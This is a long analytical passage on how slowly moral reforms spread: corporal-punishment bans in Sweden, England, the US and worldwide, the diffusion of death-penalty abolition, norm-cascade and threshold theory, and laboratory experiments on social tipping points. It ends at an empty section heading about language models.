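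Historians usually name Poland as the first country to ban corporal punishment in schools, in 1783. In England, the Humanitarian League, founded in 1891, campaigned against flogging in schools, prisons and the navy, and teachers founded a society solely against corporal punishment in 1968. In 1982 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British schools had to respect the convictions of parents who objected to it. In 1986 the House of Commons voted 231 to 230 to ban it in state schools. The ban took effect in 1987, and a ban in England's private schools followed in 1999.

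The lag for English state schools is therefore 318 years counting from the petition, 96 from the Humanitarian League and 19 from the teachers' society. The petition came 19 years before the Germantown protest against slavery, yet English teachers could legally cane pupils for 149 years after apprenticeship ended in the British colonies. The ban passed by one vote, so its exact year depended partly on luck, though the court's ruling had already made the old system hard to keep.

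### Sweden's thirteen years without a clear rule

Sweden took half a century to withdraw permission to hit children, and did so in small steps. The dates below come from the psychologist Joan Durrant's chapter in *Family Violence Against Children* (1996) and from the legal scholar Leviner's *The Swedish Prohibition against Corporal Punishment from a Comparative Perspective*.

| Year | Change in Swedish law |
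|---|---|
| 1928 | Ban in secondary schools |
| 1949 | Parents may "reprimand" children, no longer "punish" them |
| 1957 | End of parents' special defence in the penal code |
| 1958 | Ban in all schools |
| 1960 | Ban in child care institutions and reformatories |
| 1966 | End of parents' right to use corporal punishment under family law |
| 1979 | Explicit ban, including at home |

The 1960 step followed an experiment in which officials asked teachers in welfare schools to do without corporal punishment for a year and then judge the results. There was some resistance at first, but by the end of the year the headmasters no longer thought beating was necessary.

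In 1966 Sweden abolished the legal defence for parents who hit their children, 13 years before the ban for which it is known. (Leviner writes that some defence remained in the penal code even after that.) In a 1971 poll, 60% of Swedes did not know that the law had changed. In 1975 a father beat his three-year-old daughter so badly that she had bruises all over her body, and a court acquitted him, ruling that he had not exceeded his right to chastise her. In 1977, 60,000 people visited an exhibition on child abuse in Stockholm, and many signed a petition for stricter laws.

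A government commission proposed an explicit ban, and 28 of the 30 authorities consulted agreed. Little opposition remained by the time parliament passed the ban in 1979. The vote was 259 to 6 according to Durrant's chapter, but unanimous according to Leviner.

The Swedish writer Ellen Key attacked corporal punishment in *The Century of the Child* in 1900, 66 years before legal abolition and 79 years before the ban. Organized criticism began soon afterward, with a public health campaign in the first decades of the century that warned parents that physical discipline was harmful. Leviner also points to older influences that may have made Sweden quicker than other countries, including a long tradition of trusting the state in family matters and nineteenth-century laws that stopped men from hitting their wives and masters from hitting their servants.

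### Seventy bans

By the end of 1989, only Finland, Norway and Austria had followed Sweden in banning corporal punishment. That year the UN adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 19 requires states to protect children in their parents' care from "all forms of physical or mental violence". The UN committee that oversees the convention interprets this as requiring a ban, though the article doesn't mention corporal punishment.

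In August 2026 End Corporal Punishment, a campaign hosted by the World Health Organization (WHO), listed 70 states with full bans on corporal punishment of children. These are about 35% of all states but have only 15% of the world's children. Tajikistan joined the list in 2024, and the group announced bans in Thailand, the Czech Republic and Switzerland in 2025. Another 25 states have promised a full ban. Burundi set itself a deadline of 2028, according to WHO's *Governments make over 230 new pledges to prevent violence against children* (2026).

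End Corporal Punishment counts a ban at home only if the law covers all corporal punishment, however light, and leaves parents no defence such as "reasonable" punishment, according to its *Global progress towards prohibiting all corporal punishment* (2024). The group also looks for official confirmation that the government interprets the law that way. For a full ban, a state must also prohibit corporal punishment in schools, day care, alternative care such as foster homes, and penal institutions, and as a sentence for crime.

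Cuba is not on the list because its 2022 ban covered the home but not schools. Italy's highest court ruled against all violence in childrearing in 1996, but the group doesn't count Italy because parliament has never confirmed the ruling in law. Scotland and Wales have banned parental smacking, but the United Kingdom is not on the list because English law still allows "reasonable punishment". A looser test gives different dates, so Durrant's chapter puts Denmark's ban in 1986 and the group's list puts it in 1997.

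By the dates on the group's lists, four states passed full bans in the 1990s, 20 in the 2000s, 30 in the 2010s and 12 from 2020 to August 2026. The share of states without a ban that passed one each year rose from about 0.2% in the 1990s to 1.9% in the 2010s, then fell to about 1.3%. With only 12 recent bans, the fall could be chance. Save the Children's *Corporal Punishment* (2024) estimated that universal prohibition would take another 60 years at two bans a year. That is probably optimistic, because it assumes the last and most reluctant states will act as quickly as the others. At a constant 1.3% a year, it would take about 52 years for just half of the remaining states to pass a ban.

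### What Swedish surveys found

Several times before the ban, pollsters asked Swedes whether corporal punishment was sometimes necessary. The percentages below come from Durrant's chapter, except the last, which is from Durrant (2018), in *Findings of International Research on Law Reform*.

| Period | Approval at start | Approval at end | Fall in points per year | Relative fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
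| 1965–1971 | 53% | 35% | 3.0 | 7% |
| 1971–1981 | 35% | 26% | 0.9 | 3% |
| 1981–1994 | 26% | 11% | 1.2 | 6% |
| 1994–2011 | 11% | 8% | 0.2 | 2% |

In *Sweden's smacking ban*, a critique published by opponents of such laws, the psychologist Robert Larzelere argues that attitudes changed far more before the 1979 ban than after it. Measured in percentage points, approval of smacking did fall fastest in the late 1960s. But it also more than halved between 1981 and 1994, which in relative terms was almost as fast as the fall in the 1960s. The 1994 survey came from a different organization, and a change in wording could account for some of the drop.

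These polls show no sudden break in 1979, though one would be hard to detect with so few of them. Roberts collected all the available public surveys for *Changing public attitudes towards corporal punishment* (2000) to test whether the law had changed opinion, and was among the researchers who doubted that the ban was responsible. The timing fits the legal changes of the 1950s and 1960s at least as well as the 1979 ban. But most of the public in 1971 didn't know the law had changed, so the early decline probably had other causes.

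Surveys of behaviour are less frequent. Leviner cites studies from the 1960s indicating that more than 90% of Swedish children had been physically disciplined at home. *Physical Punishment in Childhood and Adolescence* describes a survey from the first years after the ban in which just over half of Swedish caregivers said they had ever hit their children, compared with just over 70% in the United States. Researchers first asked Swedish children themselves in 1994–95, and about a third said their parents had hit them at some time. After 2000 the share was about 10%.

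Most of the decline in hitting therefore seems to have come after 1979, unlike most of the decline in approval, but the data are too patchy to be sure. One survey asked parents and another asked children, and *The Effect of Banning Corporal Punishment in Europe* (Bussmann, Erthal and Schroth, 2009) gives the share of Swedish children reporting corporal punishment in 1994 as 50%, not a third. Leviner also suspects that hitting has become so taboo in Sweden that parents hesitate to admit it. Children have less reason to hide it, so their answers are more useful. Among Swedes aged 15 to 17, the share reporting violence by caregivers fell from 19% in 2008 to 13% in 2017.

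The share of Swedish children who had ever suffered serious abuse stayed at around 3% to 4% for decades, even as ordinary smacking became rare. The surveys give no evidence that the ban affected severe beatings, which were always less common than smacking. If the enforcement gap ends when ordinary smacking becomes rare, Sweden's lasted a little over 20 years from the ban, or about 35 from 1966.

### Countries that already hit less

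In the best-known comparison of countries, Bussmann and colleagues interviewed 5,000 parents face to face, 1,000 in each of five countries, between October 2007 and March 2008. They chose countries with different combinations of laws and information campaigns. They classed parents as violent if they had more than once given a child a resounding slap on the face, a beating with an object or a severe beating. They also asked parents how their own parents had treated them.

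| Country | Ban | National campaigns | Have given a mild slap on the face | Violent parents | Violent childhood, parents born before 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1979 | Continuous | 14% | 3% | 24% |
| Austria | 1989 | None | 50% | 14% | 51% |
| Germany | 2000 | Brief | 43% | 14% | 56% |
| Spain | None at the time | Since 1998 | 55% | 48% | 72% |
| France | None at the time | None | 72% | 47% | 72% |

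The survey's last question, about parents' own childhoods, is a good reason to be less certain than Bussmann and colleagues, who conclude that "there can no longer be any doubt" that bans reduce violence. Swedish parents born before 1962 were nearly all adults by the time of Sweden's ban, yet they were less than half as likely as Austrians of the same age to have had a violent childhood. In this age group, violent childhoods were also much less common in Austria and Germany than in Spain and France, decades before Austria or Germany passed a ban. The share of German parents who had a violent childhood fell from 56% among the oldest to 38% among the youngest, who had reached adulthood by the time of the ban in 2000.

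Comparing the declines roughly allows for these starting points. Between the oldest parents' own childhoods and the way parents raised their children in 2007, the violent share fell by about 39 percentage points in Austria and Germany and by about 25 in Spain and France. The bans might explain the 14-point difference. Even this estimate is uncertain, because people probably judge their own behaviour more kindly than their parents', and memories of the 1950s are unreliable.

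The same problem appears in poorer countries. Using household surveys from the early 2000s, the Center for Global development, a research institute, found that countries that later introduced bans already differed from countries without them. Support for corporal punishment was 22 percentage points lower, and its use was 20 points lower. Researchers who compare countries only after the bans will therefore attribute this earlier difference to the law. In schools, the institute found that 6% of children in countries with bans had suffered corporal punishment in the past year, compared with 18% elsewhere, but it does not attribute the whole gap to the law. Smarrelli, Wu and Hares (2024), in *Legislating to Prevent Violence against Children*, call bans necessary but not enough.

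A separate study of 88 countries by Frank Elgar linked bans to less fighting among adolescents, after accounting for national wealth and homicide rates. Elgar warned in WJCT's *What Happens When A Country Bans Spanking?* that countries with bans might have turned against spanking before they passed them.

Following the same countries through a change in the law would be better, but few have usable data. Even the campaigners' review *The positive impact of prohibition of corporal punishment on children* (2023) acknowledges that surveys before and after a ban often used different questions or samples. Where researchers can compare them, the results are mixed. In Togo, severe punishment became less common after the 2007 ban, but milder punishment increased, and so did the belief that children need it. In Ukraine, both the practice and the belief continued to decline after the ban.

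WHO's *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026) estimates that 1.2 billion children, roughly half of all children, suffer corporal punishment at home each year. About 17% had experienced severe forms, such as hard and repeated blows, in the past month. These totals are weak evidence about whether bans work, because only 15% of children live under full bans, and the worldwide figure could still be 1.2 billion if all of them were safe. But the existing bans can have achieved little globally. If children everywhere faced the same risk, completely ending corporal punishment in the 70 states with full bans would spare about 180 million children.

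### A ban without prosecutions

A ban on hitting children at home is hard to enforce because the only witness is often a small child who depends on the offender, and a light smack leaves no mark. Even if the police could prove the offense, a fine or a prison sentence for the parent might hurt the child more than the smack did.

Sweden's legislators accepted this and put the 1979 ban in the family code, with no penalty attached. Parents can still be prosecuted only for conduct that counts as assault under the penal code, which excludes causing very slight or brief pain. According to Leviner, prosecutors take up only about 15% of reported child abuse cases, and courts convict only in a few cases with clear evidence of injury. In a 2003 case, a mother hit her son hard with a spatula five to seven times until a friend stopped her, and Sweden's Supreme Court found her guilty only of petty assault.

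Supporters of bans say the law works by educating the public. Sweden's justice ministry sent a 16-page pamphlet to every household with a young child, and for two months dairies printed information about the law on milk cartons so that families would discuss it at meals. By 1981, 99% of Swedes knew about the ban, according to Durrant's chapter. Parents who admit to smacking need not fear prison, so health workers can offer advice and support earlier.

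The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Bussmann and colleagues found that parents who thought the law forbade mild corporal punishment used it less, even after adjusting for their attitudes and childhoods. But cause and effect could run the other way, since parents who smack have a motive to believe it's legal. Parents in Austria and Germany were also far less violent than those in Spain or France, though only 32% of Austrian parents and 31% of German parents knew what their law said. The law can't have directly educated the rest. The bans and the gentler parenting probably both reflected a wider change in attitudes. According to Children Are Unbeatable's *The experience of countries that have outlawed all physical punishment*, the Swedish government also credits welfare support, universal day care and greater equality between the sexes.

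Police figures are even less useful here than they are for slavery. Larzelere cites a 489% rise in child abuse cases classified as criminal assaults in Sweden from 1981 to 1994, and reports to the police kept rising afterward. Swedish researchers who studied the increase concluded that people had become more willing to report abuse, which fits the surveys better than a surge in violence would. WHO also warns that corporal punishment can appear to increase after a ban because people are more aware of it and report it more.

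### Paddling in American schools

The United States has signed but never ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and it leaves corporal punishment in schools to the states. New Jersey banned it in 1867, and no other state did until Massachusetts in 1971. In August 2026, 15 states still had laws allowing it, according to NPR's *15 states have laws that allow corporal punishment in schools*. Thirty states and Washington, D.C., explicitly ban it in all public schools, and the other five have unclear laws or none. *Corporal Punishment in U.S. Public Schools* (Samarah, Schelbe and Klika, 2026) counts 18 states that permit it, so the number depends partly on how researchers read the statutes. The American lag, counted from New Jersey's law, had reached 159 years by 2026.

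Neither the courts nor Congress has banned school corporal punishment nationwide, so state laws still differ. In 1977 the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment protects convicted criminals but not pupils. End Corporal Punishment's *Country Report for the USA* (2024) records that members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills against the practice since 2015, but that none has become law.

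Teachers in most of the country stopped using corporal punishment before the law made them. Schools reported using it nearly 100,000 times in 2017–18 and almost 32,000 times in 2021–22, or about once for every 2,000 pupils. Not every district reports, so the true number is higher. Almost all the reported cases came from eight states, mainly in the South, and Mississippi alone reported nearly 28,000 in 2017–18. Executions followed the same pattern, ending in most of the country before the law required it and continuing mainly in a few places.

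In those places many parents want schools to keep paddling as an option. One Arkansas mother told NPR that her son's school had offered her a choice between a paddling and a three-day suspension, and that she couldn't afford three days off work. She let her husband decide, and he chose the paddling because he had grown up with it. Afterwards the boy was afraid to go to school, and she now campaigns against the practice. David Vinson, a school superintendent in Oklahoma, argues that the threat of paddling deters misbehaviour and keeps in class children who would otherwise be suspended. A high school principal in the same district has paddled only two pupils in eight years, both at a parent's request.

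Americans also underestimate public support for banning corporal punishment in schools. In a 2020 survey cited in the country report, 65% supported a federal ban in public schools, but only 18% thought that most adults would. If legislators share that mistake, they may see a ban as riskier than it is. Only 32% supported banning corporal punishment everywhere, and parents in all 50 states may still legally hit their children at home.

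## Statistical studies of how reforms spread

Countries tend to adopt a reform in bunches, as they did when they abolished the death penalty in the 1990s and banned corporal punishment after 2000. If each country acted independently, with a small, steady chance of adopting the reform each year, the dates would be spread much more evenly.

One explanation is diffusion, in which one country's reform makes reform in others more likely. Governments may copy a neighbour, learn from its experience or give in to its pressure. The rival explanation is that a common shock, such as the collapse of communist rule, affected many countries at once, and that each would have acted even if the others had not. The difference affects estimates of reform lags, because a campaign's success in one country shortens the wait in others only if there is diffusion.

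### The norm life cycle

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how moral norms, or standards of behaviour that a community considers appropriate for its members, spread between states. In this account, norms go through three stages. During emergence, campaigners try to persuade governments, and few governments act without strong pressure at home. One campaigner was Henry Dunant, who helped found the Red Cross after seeing the battlefield of Solferino in 1859. During the second stage, the norm cascade, states adopt the norm in quick succession, largely because others have. Their leaders want to look legitimate, fit in and be well thought of, and states that have already adopted the norm praise or shame the rest. During the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm so much for granted that they stop arguing about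 it, as most have with women's right to vote.

A norm moves from emergence to cascade at a tipping threshold, the share of adopters beyond which the rest follow without further campaigning, though Finnemore and Sikkink expect international pressure to continue. They tentatively suggested that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. A norm could pass that minimum and still stall.

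They gave two cases as evidence. The first is women's suffrage. Twenty countries, about a third of those that existed in 1930, gave women the vote in the 82 years after the 1848 women's rights convention at Seneca Falls. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years, many without much of a campaign at home. The second case is the ban on anti-personnel land mines. About 60 countries, again roughly a third, supported it by May 1997, and 124 had accepted the treaty by December.

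Neither case is strong evidence for a threshold at one third. If the 20 states that had adopted women's suffrage by 1930 were a third of the total, only about 40 had not, so at least eight of the next 48 to adopt it must have been new states. A new state writing its first constitution is in a different position from one that has excluded women from voting for decades. The land mine figures are bunched together partly because diplomats had arranged a signing conference for that December. Both campaigns also succeeded, but Finnemore and Sikkink mention a powerful temperance campaign that never reached a tipping point, even though it was run by many of the same people as the campaigns for women's suffrage and against slavery.

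They also warned that some states' support matters more than others'. Britain and France both produced land mines, so their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 probably mattered more than the support of a country that had never used any. The cascade happened even though the United States refused to join.

### Granovetter's crowd

Finnemore and Sikkink noted that nobody had yet explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. Granovetter (1978) had described a possible mechanism twenty years earlier, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and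 so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and this one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

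For any crowd, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has joined at one moment, a share F(r) will have joined at the next, and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the altered crowd, 1% have joined and only 1% have a threshold of 1 or lower, so no one else joins.

The same reasoning applies to governments deciding on abolition. Two regions with nearly the same opinions could have very different lags because one lacks a country willing to be the second to abolish the practice. A long lag is therefore weak evidence that people there cared less about the wrong.

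Granovetter chose the thresholds in his example by hand. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, worked out what happens when they are random. Suppose one person will act alone and each of the other 99 draws a threshold from 1 to 100, with every number equally likely. Nobody follows if all 99 draw a number above 1, which has a probability of 0.99 to the 99th power, or 37%. Fontanari's formulas put the probability that all 100 join at only 1%. If the draw shifts slightly, so that the average threshold is about 45 instead of 50, the probability that nobody follows falls to 8%. If the average is about 55, it rises to 67%. Chance matters less in very large groups, but there are only about 200 states, so it may still affect whether a reform spreads among them.

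*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives reason to think that gaps stop a cascade less often than Granovetter's example implies. In its model, people occasionally made mistakes, either acting before their threshold was reached or failing to act afterwards. With an average error rate of about 3%, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because somebody usually filled the gap by acting early. Governments also act for reasons of their own, as Romania's did when it abolished the death penalty just after executing its dictator. The lack of a country ready to act second is therefore more likely to delay a cascade than to prevent it. But all of this is theory, since nobody has measured the thresholds of governments.

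### What predicts abolition of the death penalty

Researchers can test for diffusion by checking whether a country becomes more likely to abolish the death penalty once similar or nearby countries have done so. Neumayer (2008), in *Death penalty*, followed 151 countries from 1950 to 2002, during which 52 of them abolished the penalty for all crimes. He used a Cox model, in which a country's hazard rate in year t is h₀(t)·exp(βx). The baseline h₀(t) is common to all countries and can take any shape over time, x is a country's circumstances, and β is how much they matter. He reports the results as hazard ratios, where a ratio of 2 means that a country is twice as likely to abolish the penalty in a given year as an otherwise similar country.

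| Circumstance | Comparison | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | One point higher on a scale from −10 to 10 | 1.08 |
| Move towards democracy | One point higher on a scale from −2 to 3 | 1.68 |
| Abolition in the region | Region's abolitionist share is twice the world's, not equal to it | 1.89 |
| Council of Europe | Eastern European member or not | 2.74 |
| English common law | Common-law country or not | 0.47 |

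A difference of ten points on the democracy scale multiplies the hazard by about 2.1. The effect looks small per point because the scale is long. The estimate for the Council of Europe is large but imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.3 to 6. Income per person had no detectable effect, which fits poorly with the theory that countries give up cruel practices as they grow richer.

In a smaller sample that started in 1975, countries with a left-wing chief executive were more than seven times as likely to abolish the penalty. That model estimates 11 effects from only 24 abolitions, and the interval for this one runs from about 3 to 19 times, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

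Neumayer left out de facto abolition because it is hard to date, so his results are more informative about when parliaments changed the law than about when executions stopped.

Kim (2016), in *International non-governmental organizations and the abolition of the death penalty*, tested whether human rights organizations influenced abolition in 158 states from 1967 to 2010. Their engagement within a country had a strong, statistically significant association with full abolition, even after Kim controlled for the type of government, the Council of Europe and the example of other countries in the region. Kim attributes this to the groups describing the penalty as a human rights violation and lobbying legislators to repeal it. The groups may also prefer to work where they expect to succeed. The result held when Kim tested for this reverse causation, though statistical tests cannot rule it out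 completely.

Kim's main example is the Philippines, where local branches of Amnesty and several Catholic organizations lobbied to abolish the death penalty before the country did so in 2006. The president signed the law days before meeting the Pope, so the case could also illustrate the influence of a shared religion.

Anckar and Denk (2024), in *Diffusion and the Abolition of the Death Penalty*, tried to separate such channels, using their database of all independent countries since 1800. For each country and year, they calculated the share of other countries that had abolished the death penalty. They did this separately for the whole world, the same region, countries with the same main religion and former colonies of the same power. They then estimated how each share affected the country's odds of abolition the following year. The main analysis covers 11,452 country-years and 93 full abolitions.

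Each of the four shares predicted abolition when tested alone. When all four were tested together, the regional share mattered most. Democracy again made abolition more likely, powerful states were slower to abolish, and income made no difference.

The evidence that some kind of diffusion occurred is stronger than the evidence for how the channels rank. The four shares rise and fall together so closely that a single combined measure captures more than 70% of their variation. Most of Latin America, for example, is Catholic, was once Spanish and lies in neighbouring regions. Before 1980, colonial heritage predicted full abolition and region did not, but eight of the first ten abolitions took place in Latin America, where the effects of heritage and region are hard to separate in a regression. After 1980, region was the strongest channel. When Anckar and Denk counted every step towards abolition,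 not just full abolition, no single channel stood out in either period.

### Two cascades for child offenders

A reform can also cascade more than once. For *The Globalization of Childhood*, Linde (2010) searched penal codes and other records for the year each state stopped allowing executions for crimes committed before age 18. Linde found dates for more than 140 states, including those that ended the death penalty for everyone.

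| Period | States | Per year | Main causes, according to Linde |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863–1959 | 24 | 0.2 | Domestic campaigners |
| 1960–1981 | 49 | 2.2 | Decolonisation, democratisation, changes in Soviet law |
| 1985–2005 | 67 | 3.2 | Democratisation, the Soviet collapse, the rise of the European Union |

No state on the list acted from 1982 to 1984, though six or seven would have at the earlier pace. The pause may partly reflect missing data, because another 18 states probably acted during the two cascades but lack exact dates.

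Only part of the first cascade came from governments following one another's example. More than half of the European states in it were Soviet republics or satellites, and Linde accepts that Moscow coerced the satellites directly. New African states often had penal codes that their colonisers had written. The list also has some duplicates. Tanganyika appears in 1961, and Tanzania, which it became part of, appears in 1964 and 1997.

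This norm also spread without the most powerful state. The United States continued to execute people for crimes they committed as children until its Supreme Court banned the practice in 2005, the last year of the second cascade. Linde counts eight states that still had the practice after 2005, including Iran, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan.

### Imitation, common shocks and conditions of membership

Eastern Europe is the best place to test whether reforms bunch together for reasons other than imitation. Worldwide, the number of full abolitions rose from 16 in 1978–1988 to 40 in 1989–1999. Outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, it rose only from 15 to 23. So about two thirds of the increase came from one group of countries whose governments fell at nearly the same time.

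Many of those countries also wanted to join the Council of Europe, which promotes human rights and democracy. Membership brought prestige and seemed to improve a country's chances of joining the European Union. In 1996 the Council made a moratorium on executions a formal condition of entry, with full abolition to follow within three years.

The dates suggest that the change of regime mattered for some countries and the Council of Europe for others. Romania, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Croatia had abolished the death penalty by the end of 1990, years before the Council made abolition a formal condition of membership. Abolition let a new government distance itself from the old one. Bulgaria, Estonia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine did not finish until 1997–1999, several years after the change of regime, when they were already members under pressure to comply. Belarus never joined and still has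 the death penalty. But Turkmenistan abolished it in 1999 without joining, and Russia, which joined in 1996, stopped executions but never repealed the penalty.

Neumayer's estimate for the Council may be too low, because it counts only the years after a country joined and so misses governments that abolished the penalty to get in. It could also be too high, since countries tended to join as they became democratic, and a statistical adjustment may not fully separate the two effects. Neumayer calls the measure crude.

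The regional effect remained after adjustments for democratisation and Council membership. It also remained after separate adjustments for Western Europe and South America, which reformed first, so a lasting difference between those regions and the rest probably doesn't fully explain it. An unmeasured shock to one region could still produce the same pattern. The evidence for regional influence is fairly good, but it doesn't show that neighbours' arguments persuaded governments.

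The Council of Europe's pressure was still a form of diffusion, because Western European governments demanded abolition after most of them had stopped using the death penalty themselves. But it worked by offering countries something in return. Neumayer thought Europe might try the same approach with aid or trade in Africa and Asia, and that it was highly unlikely to work on the United States. If he was right, the speed of abolition in the 1990s is a poor guide to how quickly the remaining countries will abolish the penalty.

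### Looking for a break near one third

None of these studies found a break near one third, but none tested for one directly. In Neumayer's model, the baseline hazard would absorb most of the effect of a worldwide tipping point. Anckar and Denk split their data at 1980 with theories of critical mass in mind, but they chose that year because the wave had visibly begun by then. They also found that increases in the abolitionist share had a stronger effect before 1980 than after. A simple tipping model would predict the opposite, although the pre-1980 result depends on few abolitions.

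Mathias's 1978 changepoint came too early to fit the one-third claim. According to Neumayer's figures, only 15% of states had abolished the death penalty for all crimes by the end of the 1970s. The share had fallen from 16% in the 1910s to 10.5% in the 1960s, mainly because many colonies became independent with the penalty still in their laws. The share passed one third during the 1990s, and abolition slowed after that.

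A broader definition of abolition gives a figure closer to one third. Including countries that had abolished the death penalty only for ordinary crimes raises the share at the end of the 1970s to 23%. Including those that had stopped executing people without abolishing the penalty gives about 30% in 1970, shortly before the wave of abolition began. But by that measure the share was already about 27% in 1900, and it stayed near that level for 70 years without triggering a wave.

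Other reforms began to spread quickly at different levels of adoption. Only 19 of the 24 early states on Linde's list were independent in 1959, when the United Nations had 82 members, so the first cascade began when somewhat under a quarter of states had acted. The second began when more than 40% had. Bans on corporal punishment spread faster after 2000, when about 4% of states had one. The share passed one third only in the past few years, which is too recent to tell whether a cascade will follow.

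The one-third figure therefore fits two successful campaigns reasonably well, but it is not useful for forecasting. Campaigners who have persuaded 30% of states have no particular reason to expect the rest to follow soon.

### How fast reforms spread across American states

American states can copy one another too, and they share a language, a constitution and a national press. Bloomberg's 2015 comparison, *This Is How Fast America Changes Its Mind*, tracked six issues across the states: interracial marriage, prohibition, women's suffrage, abortion, same-sex marriage and recreational marijuana. In each case a few states acted early. Then a court decision or a maturing campaign prompted many others to follow quickly, which led to a change in federal law, or might lead to one for marijuana.

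It took almost 200 years for the Supreme Court to strike down the last state bans on interracial marriage, about 70 years for prohibition to enter the Constitution, and 11 years for same-sex marriage to spread from one state to all 50. The last step was also shorter for same-sex marriage than for interracial marriage. The Supreme Court went from its first major ruling on same-sex marriage to its last in two years, but took 19 years to follow a California court on interracial marriage. Bloomberg concluded that change was speeding up.

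That conclusion depends heavily on the starting dates. The period for same-sex marriage begins with the first legal weddings, while the period for interracial marriage begins in the eighteenth century, long before any national campaign. The endpoints also differ, since a constitutional amendment needs three quarters of the states and a Supreme Court ruling needs five justices. Five of the six issues had already led to national change, so the sample favors successful reforms.

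The rapid spread of same-sex marriage is also a poor example of states copying one another, because federal judges forced many of them to allow it. By Bloomberg's count, 28 states legalised it between 2013 and 2015, after only eight had before. In October 2014 the Supreme Court let stand rulings against the bans of five states, and the appeals courts that issued those rulings also had jurisdiction over six more. Eleven states thus changed within weeks because of the same court action.

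Bloomberg also suggested that marijuana might win national acceptance faster than the other issues. The first two states legalised recreational use in 2012. By 2023, same-sex marriage was legal in every state, but federal law still prohibited marijuana.

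## Experiments on how large a minority must be to change a norm

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the size of a minority and repeat the trial, which is impossible with a historical change such as the spread of women's suffrage. In the best-known experiment, a committed minority of about 25% overturned an established convention. The convention was only a name for a picture, so the figure is a poor guide to practices that people profit from or that governments enforce.

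### Naming a face

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members saw a picture of a face and each proposed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. They saw only their own choices and their partners', and didn't know how large their group was. Every group soon settled on a single name.

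The researchers then added confederates, who used the same new name in every round. Each of five trials compared a group whose minority was smaller than 25% with one whose minority was 25% or more. In the five groups with smaller minorities (21% at most), an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. With minorities of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it, and with 31% everyone did. In one trial, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

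The result is clear for such a small experiment, but no group had a minority between 21% and 25%, so the exact threshold rests partly on theory. Centola and colleagues used a model in which people choose the name that would have earned them the most over their last several interactions. With a memory of about 12 interactions, the model fitted the players' behaviour and predicted a threshold of 24.3% in a large population. The predicted threshold rises with memory length, but more and more slowly, so it stays well below half even when people remember more than 100 interactions. Simulations in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) show much the same relationship.

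Centola and colleagues warned that 25% is not a universal value, but some campaigners have treated it as one. *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, a critical forum post, quotes an advocate of "systemic change" who hopes to overturn the status quo by winning over roughly a quarter of the population. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), researchers have proposed critical minorities ranging from 3.5% to 40%. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites a survey of the field which found that tipping is a robust result, but that the threshold varies with the network and with how people think.

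In the naming game, the researchers also supplied a minority who would never give in, however much they lost by holding out. A real campaign has to find such people.

### When groups stay stuck

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, left it to the participants to start any change. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, mostly of 20, and asked them to choose repeatedly between blue and green. At first everyone earned more from blue, which became the norm. Then the payoffs changed for one player after another until everyone would have been better off with green. Players who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group was choosing the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

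If b is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and p is the largest penalty for a mismatch, the tipping threshold is 0.5 − 0.5·b/p. Once that share has switched, even a player who expects to have no influence on the others does better by following. The threshold is 43% if the gain is 14% of the penalty, and 30% if it is 40% of the penalty. Simulations predicted that groups would almost always change if the threshold was below 35%, and that the chance of change would fall quickly to zero above that.

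| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | about 40% | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest to switch | 43% | 3 of 6 |
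| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the baseline groups, no more than 20% of players ever chose green at the same time, although by the end everyone would have gained from the change. Letting players set the penalties themselves made things worse, because those who still preferred blue punished deviation, and then players who wanted green raised the penalties too, to avoid the costs of a messy transition.

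All players already knew how preferences were changing, but the poll still helped, apparently by convincing them that others would act. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary by the same researchers, reports ten successes out of 12 for the poll and the public information combined, while the working paper reports nine. By either count, both worked much better than faster feedback, which mostly let potential instigators see sooner that nobody was following them. Most people who instigated change lost money by doing so, even when the change succeeded.

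The groups in the naming game had no loyalties to defend. An experiment around the 2020 American elections, described in *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*, gave half of each group strong incentives to abandon an established choice, twice the share that was enough in the naming game. According to *Group Identities Make Fragile Tipping Points*, groups with neutral labels moved quickly to the new norm, but replacing the labels with partisan images had an extreme effect on the outcome, even though the images didn't affect anyone's pay. Opponents of abolition have usually had much stronger loyalties than an image on a screen can create.

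### Conventions among language models

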